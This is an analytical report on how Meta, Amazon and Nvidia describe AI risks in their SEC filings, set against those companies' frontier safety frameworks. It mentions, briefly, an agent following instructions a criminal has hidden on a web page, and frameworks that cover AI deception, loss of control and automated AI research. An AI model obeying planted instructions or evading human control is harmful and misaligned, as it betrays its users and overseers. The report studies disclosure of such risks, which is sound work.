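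Meta told investors about agents for months before it launched one. On the January 2026 call, Zuckerberg described agents that would use people's personal context (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*). On the July call, Meta promised agents that "work 24/7 on your behalf". It then launched Muse, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

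The AI risk factor in Meta's April 2026 report doesn't mention agents. Muse wasn't a product yet, so Meta wasn't hiding a risk that its customers already faced. But Microsoft had mentioned agents in its own AI risk factor by July 2025, and Meta had already told investors that agents were part of its plans.

The omission matters because most of the harms on Meta's list are things that AI might write or show to people. They resemble the problems of a social network, such as harmful posts, misinformation, defamation and discrimination. An agent can also do harm by acting. It could buy the wrong thing, send a private photo to the wrong person, or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden on a web page. "Data privacy" and "cybersecurity" cover some of these cases, but an investor wouldn't learn from those words that Meta planned to let its AI act for people while they sleep.

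Most of these failures would be malfunction or misuse, not loss of control. Still, an agent that works around the clock for millions of people will do most of its work with nobody watching. Meta doesn't mention human oversight in its AI risk factor, while Microsoft at least acknowledges in its own that people may need to provide it.

### Whether the spending will pay off

Like Microsoft and Alphabet, Meta gives investors more detail about the cost of AI than about its dangers. In January 2025, it said it expected AI to require more investment in infrastructure and staff. By April 2026, it said it had "significantly increased" its infrastructure investments and expected them to keep rising. The heading of a separate risk factor on expenses includes AI among the investments that are reducing Meta's cash flow, operating margin and profits.

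In its April 2026 expenses risk factor, Meta describes a cost it has already incurred, and the wording is stronger than in its AI risk factor. Meta writes in the expenses factor that its business "will be harmed" if its investments fail in the long run, whereas in the AI factor it writes "could be harmed".

Meta's risk factor on expenses gives a figure for the Reality Labs losses but not for AI. Meta may not have a meaningful figure for AI, because the same AI systems choose posts, target advertisements and run chatbots, and advertising brings in nearly all of its revenue. Without one, investors can't judge from the risk factor whether AI is losing money or already covering its costs.

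The accounts in the April 2026 report show how quickly the spending has grown.

| First quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $42.3 billion | $56.3 billion |
| Research and development | $12.2 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Purchases of property and equipment | $12.9 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Cash spent buying back shares | $12.8 billion | None |
| Operating income | $17.6 billion | $22.9 billion |

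AI infrastructure is a large part of this spending, though not all of it. In January, Meta forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, Goldman reported. Its long-term debt roughly doubled, from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion in March 2026. In its risk factor on expenses, Meta warns that it may not find financing on good terms and that new debt would add to its interest costs.

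Zuckerberg's plan to build capacity early exposes Meta to the same risk that Microsoft and Alphabet describe, that data centres will stand idle because demand arrives late. Meta describes this risk in much less detail, listing "impairment or abandonment" of data centre assets among many things that could make its results fluctuate. It doesn't explain in either the AI risk factor or the expenses risk factor what it would do with the extra capacity if superintelligence took seven years or longer.

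Meta is more detailed about what it needs from others. By April 2026 it had added its need for specialised staff to the risk factor, citing a "limited and competitive talent market", and warned that training data could become scarce or expensive. It had also added "models" to the things it needs from other companies, alongside chips, network capacity and energy. Meta discusses this dependence only in terms of availability and price, and doesn't address what would happen if another developer's model malfunctioned inside one of its products.

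Investors care about the spending. Meta's shares fell sharply when Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that the company would need to spend even more in 2026 and that he wanted to be sure it was not "underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A falling share price is good evidence that a subject is material, so Meta's lawyers have a much stronger reason to cover spending thoroughly than to cover a danger that has never moved the share price.

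In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68%. Its operating income fell 37%, to $13 billion, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Global News reported that legal troubles also hurt earnings that quarter, so AI spending doesn't explain the whole decline.

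## Amazon's filings, 2022 to 2026

None of the 24 risk factors in Amazon's February 2026 filing is devoted to AI, and none of their headings mentions it. Under those headings, Amazon mentions AI in 16 sentences or list entries, usually as one item among several. It never warns specifically that its AI might malfunction, be misused by customers, escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

AI is the main subject of only two of the 16 sentences in Amazon's risk factor. Microsoft's AI risk factor also has 16 sentences, and nearly all of them are about what could go wrong with AI.

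Amazon doesn't mark new wording, so some of these passages, all adopted by February 2026, may be years older. The 10-Ks from 2022 to 2025 probably had no AI risk factor either, since a company has little reason to delete a warning about a technology it is spending more and more on.

### Where AI appears in the risk factors

Eleven of the 24 risk factors mention AI. The table lists them in the order of the filing.

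| Subject of the risk factor | What Amazon writes about AI |
| --- | --- |
| Competition | AI increases competition and makes it easier for small or new businesses to enter. |
| New products and technologies | Developing and adopting AI may not bring the expected benefits or recoup the investment. |
| Intellectual property | AI may lead to more infringement claims. |
| Growth | Adopting AI is part of an expansion that strains managers and systems. |
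| Fluctuating results | Adoption rates may change, and so may public perceptions of Amazon's AI. |
| Data security | Amazon uses other companies' AI, and AI may help someone get around its security measures. |
| Staff | Amazon competes for AI specialists. |
| Suppliers | Few companies supply the chips that AI needs. |
| Share price | Trends in AI may move it. |
| Regulation | AI is among the fields that governments regulate. |
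| Lawsuits and investigations | AI products are among the subjects of claims against Amazon. |

Amazon presents the competitive threat as a fact, writing that AI and other technologies "continue to increase our competition". Its business description lists among its competitors services that help people find and buy goods "including through artificial intelligence". This is the closest Amazon comes to discussing AI agents. If another company's AI assistant shops well for its users, it could keep them away from Amazon's website.

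Amazon also warns that AI and its other newer activities might not earn back what it invested in them, and that it might have to write down those investments. In the same risk factor, it says that customers of its newer offerings could bring claims over "failures or quality issues", which is the closest Amazon comes to warning that its AI could malfunction. That phrase could cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it would also cover a broken satellite connection.

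One of the two sentences mainly about AI concerns intellectual property. Amazon says that "our and our customers' development and use" of AI may bring more claims of infringement "or other claims". Customers matter here because Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, rents them the computers they use to train and run models. Amazon therefore accepts that it could face claims over what customers do with AI, but its only examples involve using other people's technology or content without permission.

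Amazon's list of 23 things that can make its results fluctuate includes public perceptions of its "development and use of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and automation technologies". Like Meta's similar phrase about automation, the entry concerns people's opinions of the technology rather than its effects on them. Amazon employs about 1.6 million people and recorded $2.7 billion of severance costs in 2025, mostly for planned job cuts. It doesn't link those cuts to AI and, unlike Microsoft and Alphabet, doesn't list employment among the things AI may affect.

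Amazon mentions misuse of AI only in its passage on data security, where it writes that its protections may fail or that someone may circumvent them, "including by use of developing technologies such as artificial intelligence". Unlike Microsoft, Amazon doesn't describe how attackers might use AI, and it doesn't say whose model they might use.

The warning about chips is much better because Amazon explains in two sentences what it needs, why it might not get it and what would happen if it didn't. Amazon says it relies on a limited group of suppliers for semiconductors, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. It adds that a shortage could hurt its ability to develop and operate AI.

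Amazon is vaguer about the law. It lists AI with satellite communications and healthcare among the fields that have their own regulations, but names no AI statute. It also says it isn't clear how existing laws, such as those on libel and privacy, apply to AI. In its risk factor on lawsuits, Amazon includes AI products in a list of subjects on which it is "regularly subject to actual and threatened claims". This wording describes claims as already happening, but the admission is as weak as Alphabet's similar one.

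### Injury and death, but not from AI

Product liability is the only one of Amazon's risk factors that mentions injury or death. It says that products Amazon sells or makes can lead to claims over "personal injury or illness, death, or environmental or property damage", but it doesn't mention AI. Microsoft and Meta both connected product liability with AI in their 2026 reports.

The general wording would probably cover a faulty smart speaker or doorbell camera. It's less clear that it would cover an AI model that a customer uses through AWS, which is a service rather than a physical product. Amazon is also developing driverless cars for ride-hailing, according to management's discussion in the same filing, but its risk factors don't mention them. Alphabet's risk factors don't mention Waymo's driverless cars either.

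Amazon can be precise about harm to other people when claims arrive regularly. It largely insures itself against several kinds of liability, and at the end of 2025 it recorded $10.4 billion for these obligations, mainly for automobile liability, including liability from outside delivery companies. AI has no comparable record of accidents from which to estimate a figure, but a company can describe a risk factor without one.

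In another risk factor, Amazon warns about sellers who take payment for goods that never arrive, or who sell counterfeit or stolen ones. It describes its policies against this, says they can fail, and warns that it "could face civil or criminal liability for unlawful activities by our sellers". Amazon wrote no equivalent warning about AWS customers who might use an AI model to run a fraud or write malware, although such misuse raises much the same question about Amazon's responsibility.

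Amazon's risk factors don't discuss loss of control over AI. They don't mention AI agents or human oversight, while Microsoft's include a sentence on overseeing agents. Amazon's lists of disasters include public health crises, terrorism and extreme weather, but not AI. The risk factors also don't mention the frontier safety framework Amazon has published.

### What managers say about AI spending

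In management's discussion (Item 7), Amazon says it expects spending on technology and infrastructure to keep rising, partly to support AI, and that this can reduce free cash flow in the short term. Free cash flow is the cash that operations bring in minus spending on property and equipment. Amazon says its financial focus is long-term growth in free cash flow.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
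| Capital spending | $77.7 billion | $128.3 billion | About $220 billion planned |
| Free cash flow | $38.2 billion | $11.2 billion | Minus $42.4 billion (12 months to September) |

The 2026 figures come from D'Innocenzio (2026). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* reports that Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cash it was using up. Most of the capital spending planned for 2026 is for AI data centres, but it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites.

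In the management's discussion section of its February 2026 10-K, Amazon wrote only that it expected capital spending to increase. In its results statement for the last quarter of 2025, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, and it raised that figure to $220 billion in July. An investor who read only the 10-K would not have known that Amazon expected spending to grow by more than half.

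In the notes to its accounts, Amazon gives a figure for one cost of AI's rapid progress. At the start of 2024, it lengthened the expected life of its servers from five years to six. A year later it went back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment, explaining that technology, especially AI, was advancing faster. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, and Amazon reported the first $217 million of this in its May 2025 quarterly report. The risk factors don't mention that Amazon will have to write off a much larger stock of equipment early if AI hardware goes out of date even faster.

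Amazon writes that failing to predict demand has "from time to time" left it with too much or too little capacity in its warehouses and data centres, and can force it to write down their value. The passage doesn't use the term AI, so a keyword search would miss it, even though AI is now the main reason Amazon is building data centres.

### The stake in Anthropic

Amazon's accounts give far more detail about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, than its risk factors do about AI. Amazon began investing in the third quarter of 2023, so it had no stake to report in its February 2022 and February 2023 filings. It bought convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and some have since become nonvoting preferred stock.

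| Date | Invested in total | Value in Amazon's accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $5.3 billion | $13.8 billion |
| End of 2025 | $8.0 billion | $60.6 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $8.0 billion | $74.2 billion |

These values are partly estimates, because Anthropic's shares didn't trade on an exchange. Amazon values the notes using information such as recent share sales, and adjusts the value of the preferred stock when it observes a new price. It excludes increases in the notes' value from net income until the notes convert, but includes adjustments to the stock's value immediately.

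This can greatly change Amazon's profits. According to its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed in April, Amazon recorded gains of about $16.8 billion on Anthropic, about 42% of its pre-tax income for the quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's net income was slightly lower than a year earlier, mainly, the company said, because the earlier quarter had included a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

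Amazon has also committed much more money to AI developers since its last 10-K. The April report discloses a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic and a facility that lets Anthropic obtain up to $20 billion more as Amazon delivers computing capacity to it. Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic during the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

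Amazon also disclosed in the April report that it had invested $15 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, in the first quarter and agreed to invest another $35 billion if certain conditions are met. OpenAI expanded a $38 billion cloud agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, and the two companies agreed to offer services using OpenAI's models on AWS. Amazon is therefore an investor in and a supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

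Despite this detail, Amazon describes only its exposure as an investor. In April it wrote that its maximum loss on investments such as these is generally limited to their current value plus any money it has promised. This is a standard accounting disclosure and reasonable for the investments themselves, but it excludes the cloud sales Amazon could lose if a serious accident with Claude drove away Anthropic's customers, and the lawsuits Amazon could face if the accident happened on AWS.

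In its February 2026 risk factors, Amazon doesn't name Anthropic, but warns in general terms that the values of strategic investments "could change rapidly". Elsewhere in the filing, it calculates what it would lose on its foreign currency holdings of $29.7 billion if exchange rates moved against it by 5%, 10% or 20%. It declines to do this for its equity investments, saying that such estimates aren't practicable in current conditions and that private companies are harder to value. That's a fair point about accuracy, but the Anthropic stake was about twice as large as the currency holdings, and a 20% fall in its value would have cost Amazon about $12 billion.

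### House style or thin disclosure?

Amazon writes briefly about nearly all its risks. Its risk factors fill about 11 pages, fewer than the Fortune 500 average, and were about as long in the May 2025 quarterly report. Like AI, AWS and Amazon's satellites have no risk factor of their own. Amazon's defenders could argue that a company selling groceries, films, cloud computing and advertising can't give every technology its own heading, and that mentioning AI beside each risk it affects may be more useful than collecting everything in one place. They could add that the SEC discourages generic warnings, and that much of Meta's longer AI factor is a list.

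But Amazon writes about some other risks at greater length. It gives four paragraphs to taxes, including a dispute with the Indian tax authority, and explains how it arranges its businesses in China and India to comply with local ownership rules. It also has a separate risk factor on foreign exchange. Currency movements changed its operating income by $358 million in 2025, much less than the $1.4 billion that the shorter server lives added to its costs. Currencies could move more in another year, but AI matters at least as much to Amazon's results.

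Amazon's profit is also less diversified than its sales. AWS, the business through which Amazon sells AI, brought in 18% of sales in 2025 but 57% of operating income. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $17.8 billion, according to Xinhua, or 63% of the $28.1 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the whole company.

Amazon's house style is a good explanation for the missing heading and the small number of words, but not for the missing hazards. Its warning about GPUs follows the same style and is still specific. Amazon could have said just as briefly that customers might use AI models on AWS to commit crimes, or that it might be liable when a model causes an injury.

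## Nvidia's filings, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia sells GPUs, the chips that Amazon warns it might not be able to get enough of. In its February 2026 filing, Nvidia (2026) devotes roughly seven times as much text to export controls on its chips as to the responsible use of AI. It mentions misuse of AI as a concern of governments, and the harm it then describes is lost sales. It doesn't warn in either passage that people could lose control of an AI system or that AI could cause a catastrophe.

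### A supplier's distance from the harm

Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon offer AI systems to the public or to businesses. Nvidia mostly sells the chips, networking equipment and software that other companies use to build such systems, and those four companies are among its customers. In its annual report, Nvidia (2024) counted more than 1,600 generative AI companies building on its technology. In its February 2025 filing, it wrote that AI could serve as the brain of "computers, robots, and self-driving cars". If a self-driving car hits somebody, the carmaker and the developer of the driving software are more directly involved than Nvidia.

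That distance affects what Nvidia has to tell investors, because Item 105 covers harm to other people only to the extent that it would also hurt the company. An injured person would normally sue whoever built or ran the AI before suing the chipmaker.

If the public or governments turn against AI, Nvidia has less other business to fall back on than a company like Amazon, which also sells groceries. In fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, data centre products brought in $194 billion of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue.

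Besides supplying other companies, Nvidia releases its own open models, including Nemotron for AI agents and Cosmos for robots and other machines. Meta warns investors that it may lack insight into how people use the technology it licenses to them. Nvidia's risk factor on responsible use doesn't include a similar warning, although its open models raise the same problem.

### The responsible-use factor

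In the heading of this risk factor, Nvidia warns of reputational or financial harm and liability related to "the responsible use of our technologies, including AI in our offerings". The heading mentions AI only as an example, but nearly all of the text is about AI, so this can reasonably be treated as Nvidia's standalone AI factor. In the February 2026 filing, the text below the heading has ten sentences and 384 words.

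| Subject | Sentences | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General remarks on AI and on what Nvidia sells | 3 | 83 |
| Harm that AI might do, and weak internal policies | 1 | 92 |
| Nvidia's own use of AI | 1 | 18 |
| The cost of complying with AI rules | 4 | 150 |
| Loss of public confidence in AI | 1 | 41 |

Nvidia writes more about AI regulation than about anything AI might do. In its one sentence on harm, Nvidia mentions AI solutions with unintended consequences, violations of copyright and rights of publicity, and controversy over the effects of AI on "human rights, privacy, employment or other social, economic or political issues". Unintended consequences would be classed as malfunction, and infringement as a legal risk. The risk factor doesn't contain the word "misuse".

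Nvidia describes the risk as arising "if we enable or offer solutions", and "enable" suits a supplier because it covers systems that customers build on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia mentions other companies only in the last sentence, where it says that failing to address concerns about responsible use "by us or others" could undermine confidence in AI and slow its adoption. The possible consequences for Nvidia are damage to its brand, competitive harm and legal liability. Nvidia presents all of this as hypothetical, whereas Microsoft now admits that it has experienced unintended consequences or similar problems.

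Much of the sentence on harm repeats wording that Microsoft and Alphabet both use, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia independently assessed the danger.

Nvidia's version differs in one respect from Microsoft's and Alphabet's, which also warn that people may use or customise their AI in ways the companies didn't intend or foresee. The omission is odd, because a chip company depends even more than they do on what its customers choose to build. Nvidia's lawyers may have thought that the word "enable" already covered this risk.

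Nvidia also says it might fail to set effective internal policies for responsibly developing and using the AI models and systems it sells. It doesn't describe those policies, even though it has a published framework for AI risk. It refers to the framework only when it says that European rules could require it to tell the European Commission about some of its "Trustworthy AI processes". Like Alphabet, Nvidia presents safety work as a reporting burden.

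### How the wording changed between filings

In April 2024, CapEdge, a site that indexes SEC filings, stored a list of Nvidia's risk-factor headings that included the one on responsible use. Nvidia had therefore adopted that risk factor by its February 2024 filing at the latest. Nvidia almost certainly added the sentence about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI after its February 2025 filing, because the EU published the final version of the code in July 2025.

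Export controls are easier to date, because Nvidia gives a chronology of the government's decisions.

| Filing | What had happened by then |
| --- | --- |
| March 2022 | The US government had not yet imposed the controls on AI chips that Nvidia now describes. |
| February 2023 | In August 2022 it had restricted exports of the A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. |
| February 2024 | It had extended the controls to more chips and more countries in July and October 2023. |
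| February 2025 | It had published a plan for worldwide licensing, which it later said it would drop. The EU's AI Act had come into force. |
| February 2026 | It had required a licence for the H20 chip, and new state AI laws had taken effect. |

Nvidia also changed the heading of its risk factor on laws. In the list from April 2024, Nvidia warned that its operations "could be affected" by complex rules and didn't mention exports. By February 2026, the heading read "We are subject to complex laws" and included "restrictions on the export of our products". By then, Nvidia would have found it hard to defend describing export controls as something that might affect it.

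Nvidia's filings have given more attention to AI controls since March 2022 because the government kept changing the rules and Nvidia had to explain each change. The increase is therefore weak evidence that its managers have become more worried about AI.

### How misuse turns into lost sales

Nvidia opens its discussion of export controls with the "risks and strategic importance of AI technologies", which it says have already led to restrictions on products like its own. It attributes restrictions on products that customers can use to train and run AI models to concerns about "third-party use of AI for purposes contrary to local governmental interests", including "the misuse of AI applications, models, and solutions". The restrictions have limited who can buy and use Nvidia's technology, which hurts its results.

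The chain has four steps: somebody might misuse AI, governments worry about that, they restrict chips, and Nvidia loses sales. Nvidia uses experienced wording for the restrictions and the lost sales, but doesn't say whether anyone has misused AI or whether the governments are right to worry. Under the four questions, law counts as what goes wrong, and misuse is only the reason for the law.

Even that reason is vague. A purpose "contrary to local governmental interests" could be building a nuclear weapon or printing an opposition leaflet. Elsewhere in the passage, Nvidia refers to geopolitical tensions and "national and economic security policies", but it never mentions weapons, armed forces or surveillance. The US government, by contrast, has said publicly that China's military could use advanced chips to develop weapons. An investor who had only Nvidia's account would know that the controls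 exist and what they cost, but would struggle to explain their purpose.

Nvidia reports the financial effects far more exactly. It designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with earlier export controls. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there too.

| Event | Effect on Nvidia |
| --- | --- |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations |
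| H20 orders it could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion of revenue |
| Some H20 licences granted, August 2025 | About $60 million of revenue |
| Licence for small amounts of the stronger H200, February 2026 | No revenue by the time of the filing |

The $2.5 billion figure comes from Nvidia's (2025) results for the quarter, and the other figures are in the February 2026 filing. The charge was about 3.5% of Nvidia's operating income for the year, so the company could easily absorb it. The larger loss is the Chinese market for data centre computing products, from which Nvidia says it was "effectively foreclosed" by January 2026. It says this helped its competitors build up customers and software developers, which could help them challenge it worldwide. Nvidia calls the effect material but doesn't put a figure on it in this passage.

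Nvidia resumed sales to China on a small scale. It disclosed $2.4 billion of shipments there in the quarter to October 2026, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). That was about 2% of its revenue, and its forecast for the following quarter assumed no such sales.

### Controls on chips and on frontier models

Nvidia also warns about rules that governments might adopt. These could require chips to include tracking and "throttling mechanisms" that would disable a GPU if it detected unauthorised use or an unauthorised location. Nvidia objects that such features could create security weaknesses and expose it to liability. The objection is serious because a hacker who gained control of the mechanism might be able to shut down a data centre. After American legislators proposed making such features mandatory, China's government publicly questioned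 whether the H20 has hidden vulnerabilities, and Nvidia replied that the chip has none.

In principle, a way to disable chips remotely could also help people stop an AI system they had lost control of. Nvidia describes the mechanism only as a burden that governments might impose, and doesn't tell investors about this danger it might guard against.

Nvidia discusses frontier models in the same way. It writes that governments have considered or imposed restrictions on the hardware, software and systems used to develop frontier models, and that the United States might control networking equipment to stop customers from assembling large clusters "for frontier model training". It says such limits could "delay or halt" new systems that use its products. Nvidia cites the AI Act and state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026, but unlike Alphabet, it doesn't name the state laws. It also doesn't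 explain what legislators were afraid of.

Nvidia says its business could suffer materially if limits on other companies' models kept it from supporting applications built on Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. A chip company benefits when more people run more models, whoever made them, which is a good reason to read Nvidia's account of AI rules as that of an interested party.

### Diverted chips and a late quarterly report

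Export controls fail if somebody buys chips legally and passes them on to a banned customer. Nvidia's February 2026 filing covers this in two sentences, both about the company's reputation. Nvidia says reports of such diversion may hurt its business "even when unsubstantiated and untrue", and that "incorrect allegations" about loopholes may do the same. The filing doesn't describe what a banned customer might do with the chips.

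In November 2026, Nvidia's board began investigating the relationship between Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, and a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, according to the anonymous newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date…* The newsletter also reports that the investigation covers possible breaches of export controls, and that Nvidia is separately re-checking some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan. Neither inquiry establishes that anyone broke the rules.

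If the board finds breaches, what managers knew in February will matter. Facebook got into trouble for describing misuse of data as a possibility when it had already happened. Nvidia's warning concentrates on untrue reports, so it could draw a similar complaint if the company knew of true ones.

On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that its next quarterly report would be late, which hadn't happened since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Its latest quarterly report dates from August. Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also told investors to no longer rely on its January assessment of its financial controls, although it has found no resulting errors in its published accounts.

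The late report may contain new risk factors. In footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026), Michelle Leder, who tracks corporate filings, compared the cautionary language in Nvidia's August and November results and found that about a third of it had changed. The additions concern the board's investigation, the search for a new chief executive, data centre leases and revenue from "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power). Leder notes that such language often appears later in the risk factors. None of the additions she quotes is about harm from AI.

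### Export controls and responsible use by length

Nvidia's *10-K* (2026), filed in February, has about 2,700 words on export controls (a little under a fifth of its risk factors) and 384 on responsible use (less than 3%). The export control count runs from the first sentence on the risks of AI technologies to the last one on alleged loopholes. The risk factors total very roughly 15,000 words, based on a count of about 20,500 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

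Comparing the lengths is slightly unfair, because several hundred of the 2,700 words on export controls only recount what the government did and when. The difference in detail is more telling. Nvidia identifies the chips, dates, countries, mechanism and some of the losses involved in export controls, but no product, customer or incident when it discusses responsible use. This shows that Nvidia's lawyers can explain a complicated risk well when it has already cost the company billions of dollars. No accident involving AI on Nvidia's chips appears to have cost it that much.

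### Few customers, borrowed money and electricity

Two direct customers accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, and Nvidia estimates that some of these end customers also account for 10% or more of its revenue each. Most customers can cancel or delay an order with little notice and no penalty. They may also design their own chips, as Alphabet does.

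Many customers need outside money to build data centres. Nvidia warned in February 2026 that customers and partners might fail to get financing or become insolvent. It had given financial guarantees. It said that companies had also asked it to finance their data centres, but that it hadn't yet agreed to finance any. It was finalising an investment in OpenAI, and warned that many of the companies it invests in may never make a profit.

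The accounts in the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August show how quickly this exposure grew.

| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money customers owed Nvidia | $38.5 billion (January 2026) | $63.1 billion (July 2026) |
| Stakes in companies without a ready market for their shares | $22.3 billion (January 2026) | $51.2 billion (July 2026) |
| Purchases of equity securities over six months | $1.2 billion (to July 2025) | $42.4 billion (to July 2026) |

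Gains on equity investments also made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax income in the six months to July 2026. If the AI boom ended, Nvidia could lose orders, customers could fail to pay their bills, and its investments could lose value, all at the same time. Hudson Labs, which summarises company filings, lists extended payment terms and large unpaid customer bills among the main risks in the August report.

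Nvidia is more defensive about electricity in its risk factor on climate change, where it presents other people's concerns as the risk. It says the business could suffer from "concerns around the high absolute energy requirements of our GPUs", despite the GPUs' efficiency. In the annual review it published with the 10-K, Nvidia describes electricity as a physical limit and writes that energy bounds how much intelligence a system can produce.

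### AI in management's discussion

In Item 7 of its February 2026 filing, Nvidia says that economic pressures affect its costs, revenue and competitive position, and refers readers to its legal and regulatory risk factors. Those risk factors cover both export controls and responsible use, but only export controls have led to a large charge that managers must explain in the results.

Nvidia is more enthusiastic in its annual review, where it tells shareholders that it foresees more than $1 trillion of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips from 2025 through 2027. It also says that AI agents will run code and communicate with other systems, and that this must happen "under policy control". The risk factor on responsible use doesn't mention agents or what might happen if those policies failed.

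Nvidia has to order components long before it knows how much customers will buy. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The H20 charge is an example of the loss Nvidia can take when a government suddenly blocks sales of a chip it has already committed to make. A serious AI accident could lead governments to restrict far more than one chip, and commitments this large give Nvidia's shareholders good reason to care about that risk.

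## What the same companies say about severe AI risk elsewhere

All five companies have published policies on severe risks from AI, and several cover dangers missing from the filings. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind (Alphabet's AI laboratory) each describe AI systems that undermine or escape human control. Those three and Amazon also explain what they will do if a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. The policies and the filings have different purposes, which partly explains why they cover different dangers.

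### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind; Shane Legg, one of the laboratory's founders; Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The chief executives of the five listed companies did not sign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed such fears.

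The signatures show what some senior people believed, not a company position. Still, Microsoft filed its first 10-K after ChatGPT's release only two months after the statement, and the closest the filing came to the statement's subject was a warning about harm to "individuals, customers, or society."

### How a frontier safety framework works

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers agreed, as companies, to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Microsoft says its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) originated in these commitments, and Amazon cites them in its own policy.

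These frontier safety frameworks mostly follow the same steps. A company chooses the dangers to guard against and sets a threshold for each, which is the ability a model would need to make that danger much worse. The company then tests its most capable models, often before adding safeguards, to find out the worst they could do. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds protection, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for abuse or securing the model's weights more tightly. Senior people then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

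In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including all five companies. Nvidia calls its policy *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*.

The other four frameworks differ in age. Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, and Microsoft's dates from February 2026. Meta announced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, according to CalcSnippets' *Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework Is a Sign*. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 for an AI summit in Paris. Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year, but Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) describe the company's researchers still testing a model against the same three dangers in January 2026.

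| Danger | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes, under "advanced autonomy" | Yes, under loss of control | Yes |
| Deception or loss of control | Yes | Yes, but no thresholds yet | Yes | No |
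| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes, but no thresholds yet | No | No |

### What counts as too dangerous

Many of the thresholds depend on "uplift", meaning how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Amazon can measure this with controlled trials, in which one group has the model and the other has only existing tools such as internet search. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if its help would let somebody without expert knowledge "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".

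Microsoft grades a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. The risk is medium if the model gives somebody with a PhD in a related field some help with a known weapon, and Microsoft allows the release of such a model under its ordinary AI rules. The risk is high if the model gives that expert meaningful help with a new weapon, or gives somebody with an ordinary science education meaningful help with a known one. It is critical if the model makes a known weapon much easier for a person with little skill to build and use.

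The four companies also have thresholds or scenarios for AI that does AI research. Such research could make models improve faster than people can test them and make dangerous abilities available to more people.

| Company | When automated AI research becomes a severe concern |
| --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost. |
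| Microsoft | A model can do all the work of AI research and development "at a fraction of human labor costs". |
| Meta | "New capabilities and behaviors emerge faster than the organization's evaluation processes". |
| Amazon | A model can replace human researchers in "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models" that pose severe risks. |

Google DeepMind writes that unrestricted access to a model at this level "could be catastrophic" if attackers used it to build rapidly improving AI and nobody had an effective defence. The nearest counterpart in the filings is Microsoft's warning that AI may develop faster than the security products and standards meant to protect it.

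### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Microsoft makes the firmest promise. It requires a model rated high or critical to have enough safeguards to lower the risk to medium or low. For any risk it finds but can't sufficiently reduce, Microsoft says "we will pause development and deployment" until better methods exist.

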